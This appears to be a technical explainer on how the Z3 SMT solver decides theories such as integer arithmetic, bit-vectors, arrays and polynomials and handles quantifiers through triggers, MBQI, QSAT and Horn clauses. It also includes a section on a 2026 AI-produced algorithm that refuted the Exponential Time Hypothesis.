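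**Divisibility test.** In 3x − 3y = 1, the left side is a multiple of 3 and the right side is not, so Z3 can report a conflict without branching. The same test applies when the search fixes a variable. If the running example required 3x + y = 9 and y = 1, then 3x would have to be 8, which is not a multiple of 3. An extended version also uses the variables' bounds. In 3x + 7y + 14 = 0 with 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, the number 3x must be a multiple of 7, but it can only be 3 or 6.

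Z3 also tries to turn a fractional solution into an integer one by changing the value of one variable. Suppose y = x/2 and z = x/3, and x must lie between 3 and 10. At x = 3, y is 3/2. Changing x to 6 gives y = 3 and z = 2.

Version 4.15.0 of Z3 added a solver for equations over the integers and used it to find stronger cuts. The solver repeatedly divides by the smallest coefficient until one variable has coefficient 1. For example, it can rewrite 3x + 14y = 7 as 3(x + 4y − 2) + 2y = 1. Setting z = x + 4y − 2 gives 3z + 2y = 1, which is the same as 2(z + y) + z = 1. Setting w = z + y then gives z = 1 − 2w. Substituting back gives y = 3w − 1 and x = 7 − 14w, and the integer values of w produce all the solutions.

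Some restricted forms are much easier to decide. In difference arithmetic, every constraint has the form x − y ≤ k, as in a schedule where one job must start at least two hours after another. A solver can represent each variable as a point and each constraint as an arrow labeled k. The constraints are unsatisfiable exactly when the labels around some closed loop of arrows add up to a negative number. For example, adding x − y ≤ 2, y − z ≤ −1 and z − x ≤ −2 gives 0 ≤ −1. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds such loops in polynomial time, even when the variables are integers.

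Two theories that each take only polynomial time to decide can be NP-hard in combination, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Bjørner and Nachmanson pose a puzzle by Vaughan Pratt, which is to show that this is true of integer difference arithmetic with uninterpreted functions. One solution uses map colouring. Each country gets an integer from 0 to 2 as its colour, and the formula requires f(x) ≠ f(y) for neighbours x and y. Equal colours would give equal values of f, so neighbours must have different colours. Any valid colouring also satisfies the formula, with f(x) = x. Solving the formula therefore decides whether the map can be coloured with three colours, which is an NP-complete problem.

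### Bit-vectors and floating-point numbers

Bit-vector formulas are decidable because every variable has a fixed number of bits and therefore finitely many values. Z3 uses a method called bit-blasting to translate a bit-vector formula into one whose variables are all true or false, which the SAT solver then solves.

Take the condition x + y ≥ 2 for two-bit numbers x and y. Let x₁ and y₁ be their lower bits, x₂ and y₂ their upper bits, and z₁ and z₂ the bits of the sum. The translation is an adding circuit:

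- z₁ is true when exactly one of x₁ and y₁ is true.
- The carry c₂ is true when x₁ and y₁ are both true.
- z₂ is true when an odd number of x₂, y₂ and c₂ are true.

The sum is 2 or 3 exactly when z₂ is true, so the condition becomes z₂. For x = 3 and y = 3, all four input bits are true. Then z₁ is false, and c₂ and z₂ are true, so the sum is 2, because 6 wraps around to 2 in two-bit arithmetic. For x = 1 and y = 3, both bits of the sum are false because 4 wraps around to 0, so the condition fails.

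An adder circuit grows in proportion to the number of bits, but a multiplier grows with the square of that number. Long multiplication multiplies pairs of single bits and then adds the products. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers to get a 32-bit result takes 528 of these products. At 256 bits, it takes 32,896 products and about as many one-bit adders. The translation into circuits also hides algebraic laws. A person can apply x(y + z) = xy + xz in one step, but a SAT solver that receives only the circuits for the two sides has to prove them equal from thousands of gates.

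The problem is difficult for any method, because solving x·y = n means factoring n if x and y are greater than 1 and the word is long enough to avoid wraparound. Bjørner and colleagues report that bit-blasting has worked well for 32-bit processor instructions but has difficulty with smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that often use 256-bit numbers.

Z3 can instead represent bit-vectors as bounded integers. It then treats addition and multiplication as integer operations, without splitting them into bits, and adds facts about bitwise operations as needed. For the bitwise "and" of two N-bit numbers x and y, it starts with the facts that the result lies between 0 and 2ᴺ − 1 and is no larger than x. It examines individual bits only if the current values violate the operation's definition. This can help when a formula contains much arithmetic and few bitwise operations, but the integer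 solver must then handle the multiplication.

Deciding whether a conjunction of bit-vector constraints is satisfiable is NP-complete when the word length is fixed. The worst case is much harder when the length is part of the input, because the seven digits of "1000000" are enough to specify a million-bit variable. A solution can then be exponentially longer than the formula, and the problem belongs to NEXPTIME, a class of problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check.

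Floating-point numbers, the computer's approximation of real numbers, also have a finite number of bits. Z3 reduces their operations to operations on bit-vectors, so the theory is decidable. Its answers can differ from those for real numbers. For example, x + 1 = x has no real solution, but x = 2⁵³ satisfies it in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic with the usual rounding, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54 bits of precision and the format has only 53. Each multiplication in this format requires circuits for multiplying 53-bit numbers, rounding the result and handling special values, so formulas with many multiplications or divisions can become very large.

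### Arrays and datatypes

In the theory of arrays, reading position j of write(A, i, v) gives v if i = j and the value of A at j otherwise. Two arrays are equal if they agree at every position.

Z3 reduces these rules to equality with uninterpreted functions. For each write of v to position i of an array A, it adds the fact that position i of the resulting array contains v. When the formula also contains a read of position j from the resulting array, Z3 can add the clause "i = j or the read gives the same value as in A". If the formula includes the condition that two arrays are different, Z3 names a position where they differ. The formula contains finitely many arrays and positions, so this process ends.

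Deciding a conjunction of array constraints is NP-complete, even though it contains no "or", because Z3 may have to guess which positions are equal. A program with 100 writes and 100 reads can produce 10,000 comparisons. Z3 adds the clauses for these comparisons only when they appear relevant, which helps most when the program's positions are known numbers and the comparisons are trivial.

Datatypes describe structures such as lists and trees. A list is either nil (the empty list) or cons(h, t), where h is the first element and t is the rest of the list. Z3 adds facts that connect these parts, such as that the head of cons(h, t) is h, and again uses the equality solver for most of the reasoning.

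The equation x = cons(1, x) has no solution because a finite list cannot contain itself. Equality reasoning alone does not find this contradiction, so Z3 searches for such cycles before it returns "sat". If a list's form is not determined, Z3 tries nil first, then a longer list if that fails. Deciding conjunctions is NP-complete when the solver must choose among several constructors.

The theory does not specify the head of the empty list, so "head(nil) = 5" is satisfiable, although taking the head of an empty list would cause an error in most programming languages. A user who wants to exclude this case has to add the condition that the list is not empty.

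### Polynomials over the reals

Simplex alone cannot decide formulas that multiply variables together. Tarski proved in the first half of the twentieth century that polynomial constraints over the reals are still decidable, and Collins published a more practical method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, in 1975. It divides the space of possible values into finitely many cells within which no polynomial in the formula changes sign, so testing one point in each cell is enough.

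Consider these two constraints:

x·y > 1 and x² + y² < 1

The first describes the regions beyond the two branches of the curve x·y = 1, and the second describes the inside of a circle. As x increases, the arrangement of the two boundaries changes only at x = −1, where the circle begins; at x = 0, where the curve has no point; and at x = 1, where the circle ends. The line of x values therefore divides into three points and four intervals.

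One test value is enough for each interval or boundary point. At x = 1/2, the constraints require y > 2 and y² < 3/4, which is impossible, so no x between 0 and 1 works. The other test values, −2, −1, −1/2, 0, 1 and 2, also fail, so the constraints have no real solution.

In the worst case, the number of cells grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. Other algorithms need only a polynomial amount of memory but can still take exponential time. NLSAT, Z3's engine for these formulas, builds cells only as it needs them. It chooses a value such as x = 1/2 and looks for a y that fits. If no y fits, it computes the cell around 1/2 and, as in the main loop, learns a clause from the failure, which here excludes the whole interval from 0 to 1.

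NLSAT is complete for real polynomials, given enough time and memory. Its developers keep changing how it computes cells. According to the Z3 release notes, version 4.15.5 adopted a new method that builds a cell one variable at a time. Version 5.0.0 added a way to approximate part of a cell by linear constraints, which are easier to handle.

The main loop tries faster methods before it calls NLSAT. One is to rearrange an expression in several ways to find useful bounds. For example, suppose x ≥ 2, y ≥ −1 and z ≥ 2. Bounding xy and xz separately gives no lower bound for xy + xz, because xy has none. But xy + xz equals x(y + z), and y + z is at least 1, so the expression is at least 2·1 = 2.

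### Polynomials over the integers

The constraints x > 1, y > 1 and x·y < 3 have a real solution, x = y = 1.5, but no integer solution, since both integers would be at least 2 and their product at least 4. This case is easy, but no procedure can decide all polynomial constraints over the integers.

Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900, asked for a method to determine whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution. Davis, Putnam and Robinson published a major step in 1961, and Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no such method exists. For every computer program, one can construct a polynomial equation that has an integer solution exactly when the program stops. A method for the equations would therefore also determine which programs stop, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

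Showing that a formula has a solution is easier than showing that it has none. A program that tries all integers in order of size will eventually find a solution if there is one, though it may take too long to be useful. If there is none, the program runs forever, and no proof system can prove every unsatisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

Sums of three cubes show how little the form of an equation reveals. For x³ + y³ + z³ = 4, remainders settle the matter. A cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and no three of these add up to a number with remainder 4. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 has no such obstacle, but nobody knew a solution until Booker and Sutherland found one in 2019, after more than a million hours of computer time:

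- x = −80,538,738,812,075,974
- y = 80,435,758,145,817,515
- z = 12,602,123,297,335,631

Z3 could check this solution almost instantly by substituting the values. It has no general method that would have found them.

Z3 instead applies a series of partial methods. It replaces each product, such as x·y, with a new variable m and solves the remaining linear constraints. If those are unsatisfiable, so is the original formula. If they have a solution in which m equals x·y, Z3 returns "sat". Otherwise it tries to repair the values, or adds a linear fact about multiplication that the current values violate. According to Bjørner and Nachmanson, this last technique, called incremental linearization, makes the biggest difference to Z3's performance on integer polynomials.

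In the example above, the linear solver has x ≥ 2, y ≥ 2 and m ≤ 2, and may return x = y = m = 2. But 2·2 is 4, so m is too small. Z3 can add this fact:

if x > 1 and y > 1, then (x − 1)(y − 1) > 0

Multiplying out the bracket and writing m for x·y gives m > x + y − 1. Since x and y are at least 2, m is greater than 3, but this contradicts m ≤ 2. Z3 returns "unsat" without exploring other values of x and y.

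Other facts apply only to integers. For example, if x·y = z and 0 ≤ z < x, then z must be 0, because it is a multiple of x. Z3 leaves out some similar rules that could make it produce new facts forever. It also uses NLSAT. If NLSAT returns a fractional value for an integer variable, between the integers k and k + 1, Z3 requires the variable to be at most k or at least k + 1 and runs NLSAT again.

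Combining methods for real polynomials and for linear integer arithmetic therefore handles many practical formulas, but not all. Bjørner and Nachmanson call the results "still very fragile" and say this theory is the difficult part of verification tools such as F\*. Bounding the variables makes the problem decidable again, but not necessarily fast to solve. For instance, auditors of smart contracts ask about integers from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1, a finite range with far too many cases for a computer to try.

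### Strings, finite sets and transcendental functions

String formulas combine equations between pieces of text with arithmetic on their lengths. For example, the equation x + "a" = "a" + x, where + joins strings, is true when x is empty or contains only the letter "a". Makanin proved in 1977 that such equations are decidable. It was still unknown in 2025 whether they stay decidable when linear constraints on lengths are added. One obstacle is that linear arithmetic cannot always describe the possible lengths of the solutions. If formulas can also use a function that converts strings to numbers, the problem is undecidable.

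Z3 passes information between its string, equality and arithmetic solvers. It also handles regular expressions, which are patterns for text, by computing what must follow each character. For repetitions of "ab", reading "a" leaves a pattern that requires "b" and then any further repetitions of "ab". The same calculation works for the intersection of two patterns and for the complement of one, which is all the text it does not match. Version 5.0.0 added a procedure that determines whether two fully specified patterns match the same strings. Questions about patterns alone are decidable, but the procedure can be slow because combining patterns can produce many intermediate ones.

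The finite-set solver in version 5.0.0 covers membership, subsets, union, intersection and difference. Formulas without quantifiers that use these operations and the sizes of sets are decidable. According to the release notes, the solver only partly supports integer ranges and applying a function to every member, and its support for sizes is not optimized. Reasoning about sizes can be slow because sets can overlap in many ways. Three sets divide their possible members into eight groups, and a method that counts each group separately would need over a million groups for 20 sets. Z3 is therefore likely to give fewer reliable answers for finite sets than for arrays or datatypes.

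Transcendental functions include sine and the exponential function. Adding sine to formulas over real polynomials makes them undecidable, because the formulas can then define the integers. The conditions sin(p) = 0 and 3 < p < 4 force p to be π, so sin(p·x) = 0 holds exactly when x is an integer. A procedure that decided such formulas could therefore decide whether any polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can solve.

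Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that formulas with the exponential function but without sine are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about exponentials that was unproved at the time, is true. Their result did not give a practical solver. Z3 can calculate exactly with π and e, but calculating with given numbers is much easier than solving for unknown ones. Bjørner and Nachmanson's possible next steps for real arithmetic include the weaker goal of letting numerical methods accept a solution that satisfies the constraints within a small tolerance.

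### What a faster algorithm for SAT changed

In October 2026, AI systems overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow SAT must be. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, in which every clause has three literals, needs time 2ᶜⁿ for the hardest formulas with n variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

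OpenAI's algorithm disproves this for any fixed clause length. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is

2 to the power O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The O allows for a constant factor. The exponent still increases with n, but more slowly than n, so no constant c can satisfy the hypothesis. The proof has a version in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent proof, which also has a Lean version.

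The improvement appears extremely slowly as the number of variables grows. With base-2 logarithms and the constant ignored, log log n / √(log n) is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ variables. The algorithm's actual constants are far less favourable. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version with the best bound simply tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, that version is an exhaustive search, whereas Z3's search learns from each conflict.

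Fortnow expects no practical adaptation of the algorithm to change this. "It will never beat CDCL", he writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). His prediction covers future algorithms, so it is a stronger claim than Szeider's calculation, which covers only OpenAI's. Recht's *Galactus the Devourer* (2026) uses the episode to argue that complexity theory has lost sight of the practical problems that first led researchers to study efficient algorithms.

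The theoretical gain also does not transfer automatically to other theories. Fortnow notes that translating a problem into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the new bound becomes useless. The same concern applies to bit-blasting. Two 256-bit numbers have 512 unknown bits, but the circuit that multiplies them adds tens of thousands of variables, and the algorithm's bound depends on the total number of variables.

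The P versus NP question is whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms. It was still open in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), and Fortnow does not expect AI to settle it soon. Even a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT might be too slow to use, and undecidable theories would remain undecidable.

### The theories compared

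The complexities in this table are for conjunctions without quantifiers. "Decidable" refers to the theory, so Z3 may still run out of time or return "unknown".

| Theory | Z3's main method | Decidable? | Worst case | Common cause of slow searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, uninterpreted functions | Congruence closure | Yes | Polynomial | Many case splits in the surrounding formula |
| Linear real arithmetic | Simplex | Yes | Polynomial | Very long exact fractions |
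| Linear integer arithmetic | Simplex, integer tests, branching, cuts | Yes | NP-complete | Many fractional solutions to exclude |
| Bit-vectors | Translation to Boolean circuits | Yes | NP-complete for fixed lengths | Multiplication and division of long words |
| Floating point | Translation to bit-vectors | Yes | NP-complete for fixed formats | Multiplication, division and rounding |
| Arrays | Reduction to equality | Yes | NP-complete | Many possibly equal positions |
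| Datatypes | Reduction to equality, check for cycles | Yes | NP-complete | Many possible constructors |
| Real polynomials | Linear facts and bounds, then NLSAT | Yes | At least NP-hard; polynomial memory is enough | Many variables multiplied together |
| Finite sets | Dedicated solver, partly complete | Yes for basic operations and sizes | NP-complete for these | Sizes of overlapping sets |
| Strings with lengths | Cooperation of string and arithmetic solvers | Open in 2025; no with number conversion | Not established | Long strings, interacting equations and lengths |
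| Integer polynomials | Layers of partial methods | No | No general procedure | Proving that no solution exists |
| Real polynomials with sine | No complete method | No | No general procedure | Proving that no solution exists |

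## Quantifiers, recursion and the answer "unknown"

Many statements about programs begin with "for all". An array is sorted, for example, if for all positions i and j with i ≤ j, the value at i is at most the value at j. Z3 can decide formulas that combine linear integer arithmetic with functions if they have no quantifiers. Adding "for all" makes this combination undecidable, and Z3 has to choose which particular cases to examine.

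"There exists" is easier to handle. Z3 replaces "there exists a y with y > 5" with "c > 5", where c is a new name. Inside a "for all", the replacement has to depend on the variable, so "for all x there exists a y with y > x" becomes "for all x, s(x) > x", where s is a new function. The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one is.

### Why no procedure decides every formula

First-order logic has quantifiers, functions and relations but no built-in arithmetic. Church and Turing proved independently in 1936 that no procedure decides it. This is because a formula can describe a program's first state and how each state leads to the next, and claim that the program never reaches a final state. These statements contradict each other exactly when the program stops, so a procedure that decided all such formulas would determine which programs stop, which no procedure can do.

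A program can detect that a first-order formula is unsatisfiable by trying instances of its "for all" statements. An instance replaces the variable with a particular term, so "Socrates is mortal if he is human" is an instance of "all humans are mortal". If the formula is unsatisfiable, some finite set of instances is contradictory, and a program that tries all instances in turn will eventually find it. If the formula is satisfiable, the program may run forever.

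Integer arithmetic removes even this half. Consider two statements about a function m, for all integers x and y:

- m(x, 0) = 0
- m(x, y + 1) = m(x, y) + x

They use only addition, but multiplication is the only function m that satisfies them. Any polynomial equation over the integers can therefore be written with linear arithmetic, one function and "for all". No procedure can return "unsat" for every unsatisfiable formula of this kind, just as none can for the equations themselves.

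### Triggers

Z3's main method for "for all" statements is to add instances that look useful and let the ordinary search deal with them. A trigger is a term pattern that tells Z3 when to add one. Take these three conditions:

for all x, f(g(x)) = x; g(a) = g(b); a ≠ b

They are unsatisfiable because f undoes g, so g cannot give the same result for two different inputs. In the SMT-LIB version below, `:pattern` introduces the trigger, and the first two lines turn off Z3's other methods for quantifiers.

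```
(set-option :smt.auto_config false)
(set-option :smt.mbqi false)
(declare-sort Thing 0)
(declare-fun f (Thing) Thing)
(declare-fun g (Thing) Thing)
(declare-const a Thing)
(declare-const b Thing)

(assert (forall ((x Thing))
          (! (= (f (g x)) x) :pattern ((g x)))))
(assert (= (g a) (g b)))
(assert (not (= a b)))
(check-sat)                        ; unsat
```

The trigger g(x) matches the terms g(a) and g(b), so Z3 adds the instances f(g(a)) = a and f(g(b)) = b. Since g(a) = g(b), congruence gives f(g(a)) = f(g(b)), and therefore a = b, which contradicts a ≠ b.

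Z3 fails with the trigger f(g(x)). The formula contains no term of the form f(g(...)), so Z3 never adds an instance. Microsoft's online guide uses this pair of triggers to show how much the choice matters. If the user doesn't write a trigger, Z3 picks one.

Z3 also uses the equalities it knows when it looks for matches. The technique is therefore called E-matching, where E stands for equality. Bjørner and colleagues illustrate it with these conditions:

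for all x, f(g(x, c)) = a; b = c; g(c, b) = c; f(b) ≠ a

The trigger g(x, c) requires c as the second argument, and the only candidate is g(c, b). Because b = c, it matches with x = c. The new instance is f(g(c, c)) = a. Since g(c, c) equals g(c, b), which equals c and therefore b, the instance implies f(b) = a, a contradiction.

A large formula may contain thousands of triggers and terms, and every merge of two equality classes can create new matches. Z3 reduces the work by compiling triggers into instructions, so that triggers with the same beginning can be matched together up to the point where they differ. It also keeps an index of which functions appear inside which others. If a trigger has g inside f, a merge can create a new match only when one class contains a g-term and the other contains an argument of f.

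A short trigger can still fire far too often. For the rule "if x is a subtype of y and y is a subtype of z, then x is a subtype of z", a natural trigger is the pair of terms subtype(x, y) and subtype(y, z). Given a chain of 100 types, each a subtype of the next, Z3 starts with 99 facts and can end up with 161,700 instances, one for each set of three types in the chain. Users can assign a weight to a "for all" statement. Z3 adds instances of weight 0 immediately and queues heavier ones, delaying the heaviest until the search has no other steps left. Since version 4.15.3, a user's program can also intercept each instance and block it, as Z3's *UserPropagator Quantifier Instantiation Callback Examples* (2025) demonstrate.

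A trigger that is too narrow can hide a contradiction in the premises. *Identifying Overly Restrictive Matching Patterns in SMT-based Program Verifiers (Extended Version)* (Bugariu, Ter-Gabrielyan and Müller, 2023) uses the statement "for all integers x and y, x = y and not f(x, y)" with the trigger f(x, y). The statement is false, since 1 and 2 are different integers, but the trigger never fires if no other part of the formula contains f. A program verifier with such a premise would seem to work normally until some query contained f, and from then on it could "prove" anything.

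### Matching loops

An instance can contain new terms, which may match triggers in their turn. Suppose a formula contains "person(anna)" and this rule, with the trigger person(x):

for all x, if person(x), then person(mother(x))

The term person(anna) matches the trigger, and the resulting instance contains the new term person(mother(anna)). That term also matches the trigger and produces person(mother(mother(anna))), and this endless repetition is called a matching loop. According to *Finding Conflicting Instances*, even without a loop, E-matching often produces so many instances that a solver slows down or runs out of memory.

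The trigger person(mother(x)) breaks the loop because it fires only when the formula already contains a matching term, and the instance then adds no new terms. However, Z3 no longer derives person(mother(anna)) until that term appears elsewhere in the formula. Loops are harder to spot when they pass through several rules, each of which looks harmless alone.

### Model-based quantifier instantiation

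Z3 can use triggers only to prove "unsat". If Z3 adds every matching instance and finds no contradiction, an instance that no trigger matched might still produce one, so Z3 cannot return "sat".

Model-based quantifier instantiation, or MBQI, can. ("Model" again means a satisfying assignment.) Z3 builds a candidate assignment from the quantifier-free part of the formula, looks for a value that violates a "for all" statement, adds the corresponding instance, and repeats. Take these conditions on integers:

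f(b) = 2; b ≥ 5; for all x, if x > a, then f(x) ≥ 10

The search may go as follows:

1. Z3 ignores the "for all" statement and finds a = 0 and b = 5, with f(x) = 2 for every x. It then looks for an x with x > 0 and f(x) < 10, and finds x = 5. The term b has this value, so Z3 adds the instance "if b > a, then f(b) ≥ 10".
2. Since f(b) is 2, the instance forces b ≤ a. The next candidate has a = 5 and b = 5, and f is still 2 everywhere. Now x = 6 violates the statement. The term a + 1 has this value, so Z3 adds f(a + 1) ≥ 10.
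3. The third candidate has f(5) = 2 and f(6) = 10. Z3 fills in the rest of f from these values, with 2 for every number up to 5 and 10 for every number from 6 on. No x violates the statement, so Z3 returns "sat".

Each search for a violation is a problem without quantifiers, because the candidate gives f a definite value everywhere. If the instances ever contradict each other, Z3 returns "unsat". But the loop may continue forever, with each candidate failing at a new value.

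By default Z3 uses both triggers and MBQI, but some tools turn one of them off. F\*'s *Quantifiers and patterns* explains that the F\* verifier turns MBQI off because it is too unpredictable and does not scale. Alive2, a checker for compiler optimizations, turns triggers off and allows MBQI a million rounds. The better choice depends on the formulas, and users usually have to find it by trial and error.

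### Where a finite set of instances is enough

For some fragments, a finite set of instances settles the answer. MBQI then always finishes, given enough time and memory.

**Effectively propositional formulas** contain relations, equality and named objects, but no functions, and every "there exists" comes before every "for all". If a formula has n named objects and m variables under "for all", there are only nᵐ ways to replace the variables with names. If the resulting instances are satisfiable together, a world that contains only the named objects satisfies the original formula.

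*Quantified Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Bjørner, 2025) uses subtypes in a programming language as an example. With five named types, a rule about three types has 5³ = 125 instances. The syllogism about Socrates and Zeus also belongs to this fragment, which is why Z3 could answer "sat" for it despite the "for all". One function such as mother(x) takes a formula out of the fragment, because it generates infinitely many new terms. A "there exists" inside a "for all" does the same, because Z3 replaces it with a function.

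**The array property fragment**, which Bradley, Manna and Sipma described in 2006, allows statements about all positions of an array, such as that the array is sorted, if they compare positions only in simple ways. In Bjørner's example, an array A has two positions k < l with at least one position between them, and four numbers satisfy w < x < y < z. The array is sorted after storing w at k and x at l, and also after storing y at k and z at l instead.

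These conditions contradict each other at position k + 1. The value there is the same in both versions, but it must be at most x in the first and at least y, which is greater than x, in the second. Z3 needs only a few instances because positions between the same named positions behave alike. A statement such as "A[u] ≤ A[u + 1] for all u" falls outside the fragment. It links each position only to its neighbour, so a contradiction between positions 0 and n may need n instances, and n may be unknown.

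**Essentially uninterpreted formulas**, which Ge and de Moura described in 2009, include the array property fragment. Their "for all" variables appear only as arguments of functions and relations without fixed meaning, apart from limited arithmetic such as x ≤ n or f(x + a). Z3 computes from the formula which terms to substitute for these variables. MBQI decides the formula if the set of terms is finite, but if it is infinite, Z3 may search forever, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. For example, "for all x, f(x) < f(f(x))" and "for all x, f(x) < a" contradict each other over the integers, because together they require an endless increasing sequence of integers below a. But Z3 can satisfy any finite set of their instances by choosing a large enough value for a, so it never reaches a contradiction.

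The rule about mothers also has infinitely many terms to try. MBQI can still return "sat" by trying the assignment in which Anna is her own mother, because no premise excludes it.

Bit-vector formulas with functions remain decidable when a user adds quantifiers, but the worst case becomes even harder.

### Eliminating quantifiers

Some theories allow a different approach, which is to replace a formula with an equivalent one that has no quantifiers. Linear arithmetic over the reals is the simplest case. Bjørner uses this example:

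there exists an x with 2y ≤ x, y − z ≤ x and x ≤ z

Such an x exists exactly when both lower bounds are at most z, so the formula is equivalent to "2y ≤ z and y − z ≤ z", which no longer contains x. A "for all" needs no separate method, because "for all x, P" means the same as "there is no x for which P is false".

Comparing bounds can give the wrong answer over the integers. The conditions 3 ≤ 2x and 3x ≤ 5 put x between 1.5 and about 1.67, where there is no integer. Multiplying the first condition by 3 and the second by 2 gives 9 ≤ 6x ≤ 10, and the test "9 ≤ 10" succeeds even though no solution exists. A correct method adds divisibility conditions. Presburger showed in 1929 that linear integer arithmetic is decidable this way, but the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Tarski's method for polynomials over the reals also covers quantifiers.

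Full elimination often produces enormous formulas. With 100 lower and 100 upper bounds on x, it must compare 10,000 pairs, and each further variable multiplies the work. Z3's QSAT engine instead eliminates variables only for the case that matches their current values. If y = 1 and z = 6, the lower bounds in Bjørner's example are 2y = 2 and y − z = −5. QSAT takes the larger one, 2y, and obtains "y − z ≤ 2y and 2y ≤ z", which covers all cases in which 2y is the larger bound. With 100 bounds on each side, the same step produces 199 conditions.

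QSAT treats a formula as a game between two players. One chooses values for the "there exists" variables to make the formula true, and the other chooses values for the "for all" variables to make it false. For example, take the claim that for every real x there is a real y with x < y < x + 1. If the "for all" player picks x = 0, the other can reply y = 1/2. Eliminating y shows that a reply exists whenever x < x + 1. This holds for every x, so the solver doesn't need to try other values, and the claim is true. Over the integers the claim is false, because no integer lies strictly between 0 and 1.

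One version of QSAT covers linear arithmetic, datatypes, bit-vectors and arrays, and another covers real polynomials. Neither can eliminate x from a formula such as "there exists an x with f(x) = y", where f has no fixed meaning, because the formula has no equivalent without quantifiers. Program verifiers use such functions heavily, so they mostly rely on instances of the quantified formulas.

### Horn clauses and loop invariants

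To prove something about a loop, a person usually looks for an invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and still holds after every pass. Suppose a program starts with x = 1 and y = 0, and each pass adds x to y and then adds 1 to x. The claim is that y is never negative. Three rules about an unknown relation Inv express the problem:

- Inv(1, 0)
- if Inv(x, y), then Inv(x + 1, y + x)
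- if Inv(x, y) and y < 0, then false

Rules of this form are constrained Horn clauses. The engine SPACER searches for a definition of Inv that makes all of them true for all x and y. The claim "y ≥ 0" alone is not enough, because x = −5 and y = 0 satisfy it, but the next pass makes y negative.

SPACER keeps a series of descriptions. The i-th covers every state that the program can reach in at most i passes, and may also include states that the program never reaches. SPACER looks for a state that violates the claim and works backwards from it. Here it may find that x = −5 and y = 0 would lead to a violation. It then checks whether the program can reach this state. The program cannot, so SPACER excludes the state and tries to exclude as many similar ones as possible, for example with the condition x ≥ 0. When a description covers no states beyond those in the previous one, SPACER has found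 an invariant, in this case "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0". If the backward search reaches the starting state, SPACER has found a run of the program that violates the claim.

For Horn clauses, the answers mean the opposite of what they mean in a refutation test. "Sat" means that an invariant exists and the claim is true, while "unsat" means that the program can violate the claim.

The method also works for recursive functions. Bjørner's example is McCarthy's 91 function, which returns x − 10 if x is greater than 100 and otherwise applies itself twice to x + 11. The claim is that it returns 91 for every x up to 101. This is hard to see from the definition, because computing the value for 99 requires applying the function to 110, 100, 111 and 101 in turn. The Horn clauses use a relation mc(x, r), meaning that input x gives result r. One solution is "r = x − 10 if x > 100, and r = 91 otherwise", which a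 user can check against each rule without following any computation.

SPACER mainly handles arithmetic and has more limited support for arrays, bit-vectors and datatypes. Finding invariants for loops over the integers is undecidable, so SPACER can also run forever.

### Recursive definitions and induction

Z3's main loop has no counterpart to this search for invariants. The length of a list has a two-part definition:

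- len(nil) = 0
- len(cons(h, t)) = 1 + len(t)

Every list has length at least 0, but Z3 cannot prove this from the recursive definition of len. It starts by assuming the negation, that some list l has len(l) < 0. If l is empty, its length is 0, which is a contradiction. Otherwise l has a tail t₁ with len(t₁) < −1. If t₁ is empty, this is again a contradiction, and if not, it has a tail t₂ with len(t₂) < −2. Z3 keeps unfolding the definition, but each time the case of a longer list remains.

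More time doesn't help, because no finite number of unfoldings produces a contradiction. After each one, Z3 can still assign a negative length to the last tail, where it has not yet applied the definition.

A person would use induction, which covers all lists in two steps. Z3 can prove both steps if the user states them as separate queries:

1. The empty list has length at least 0. The negation, len(nil) < 0, is unsatisfiable after one unfolding.
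2. If a list t has length at least 0, so does cons(h, t). The conditions len(t) ≥ 0 and 1 + len(t) < 0 are unsatisfiable.

The user can then assert the lemma "for all l, len(l) ≥ 0" with the trigger len(l), and Z3 will apply it in later queries. Z3 does not check that the two queries justify the lemma. A mistake in the induction can make the premises inconsistent, and then every later claim appears to follow. Verification tools often generate the two queries themselves to avoid such mistakes.

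Finding the right lemma can be harder than proving it. For example, proving by induction that reversing a list twice gives back the original requires a lemma about reversing two lists joined together, which needs its own induction. Some other provers automate part of this work. *Induction with Recursive Definitions in Superposition* (Hajdu, 2021) describes a method that generates induction steps from the recursive definitions and can generalize the claim when necessary.

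Unfolding is still useful for finding counterexamples. If a user asks for a list of length 3, Z3 finds one after four unfoldings. An incorrect claim about lists often fails for a short list, and Z3 can return that list as a counterexample.

### Reasons for "unknown"

After "unknown", the command `(get-info :reason-unknown)` prints a short explanation. The wording varies between versions and settings, but these are the common forms:

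| Reason | Usual cause | What a user can try |
|---|---|---|
| `timeout` or `canceled` | The time limit ran out, or another program stopped the search | A simpler formula, more time, or a search for matching loops |
| `memout` | Z3 reached its memory limit | Smaller queries, narrower triggers, or more memory |
| `max. resource limit exceeded` | Z3 used up a set number of steps | A higher limit or a simpler formula |
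| `(incomplete quantifiers)` | Z3 found no contradiction but could not confirm a "for all" statement | Other triggers, MBQI, a lemma, or a decidable fragment |
| `(incomplete (theory arithmetic))` | Usually products of integer variables | Bounds on the variables, or a function in place of multiplication |

A step limit gives more consistent results than a time limit because the same version of Z3 with the same settings uses the same number of steps on fast and slow computers.

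A time-out gives the least information. The cause may be a matching loop, an induction that Z3 cannot do, or a large but decidable problem. The option `smt.qi.profile` helps to distinguish these by printing how many instances Z3 has made of each "for all" statement. If one statement has a hundred thousand instances and the others have a few dozen, its trigger is the first thing to examine. If the counts are low, the cause is probably arithmetic or the number of case splits.

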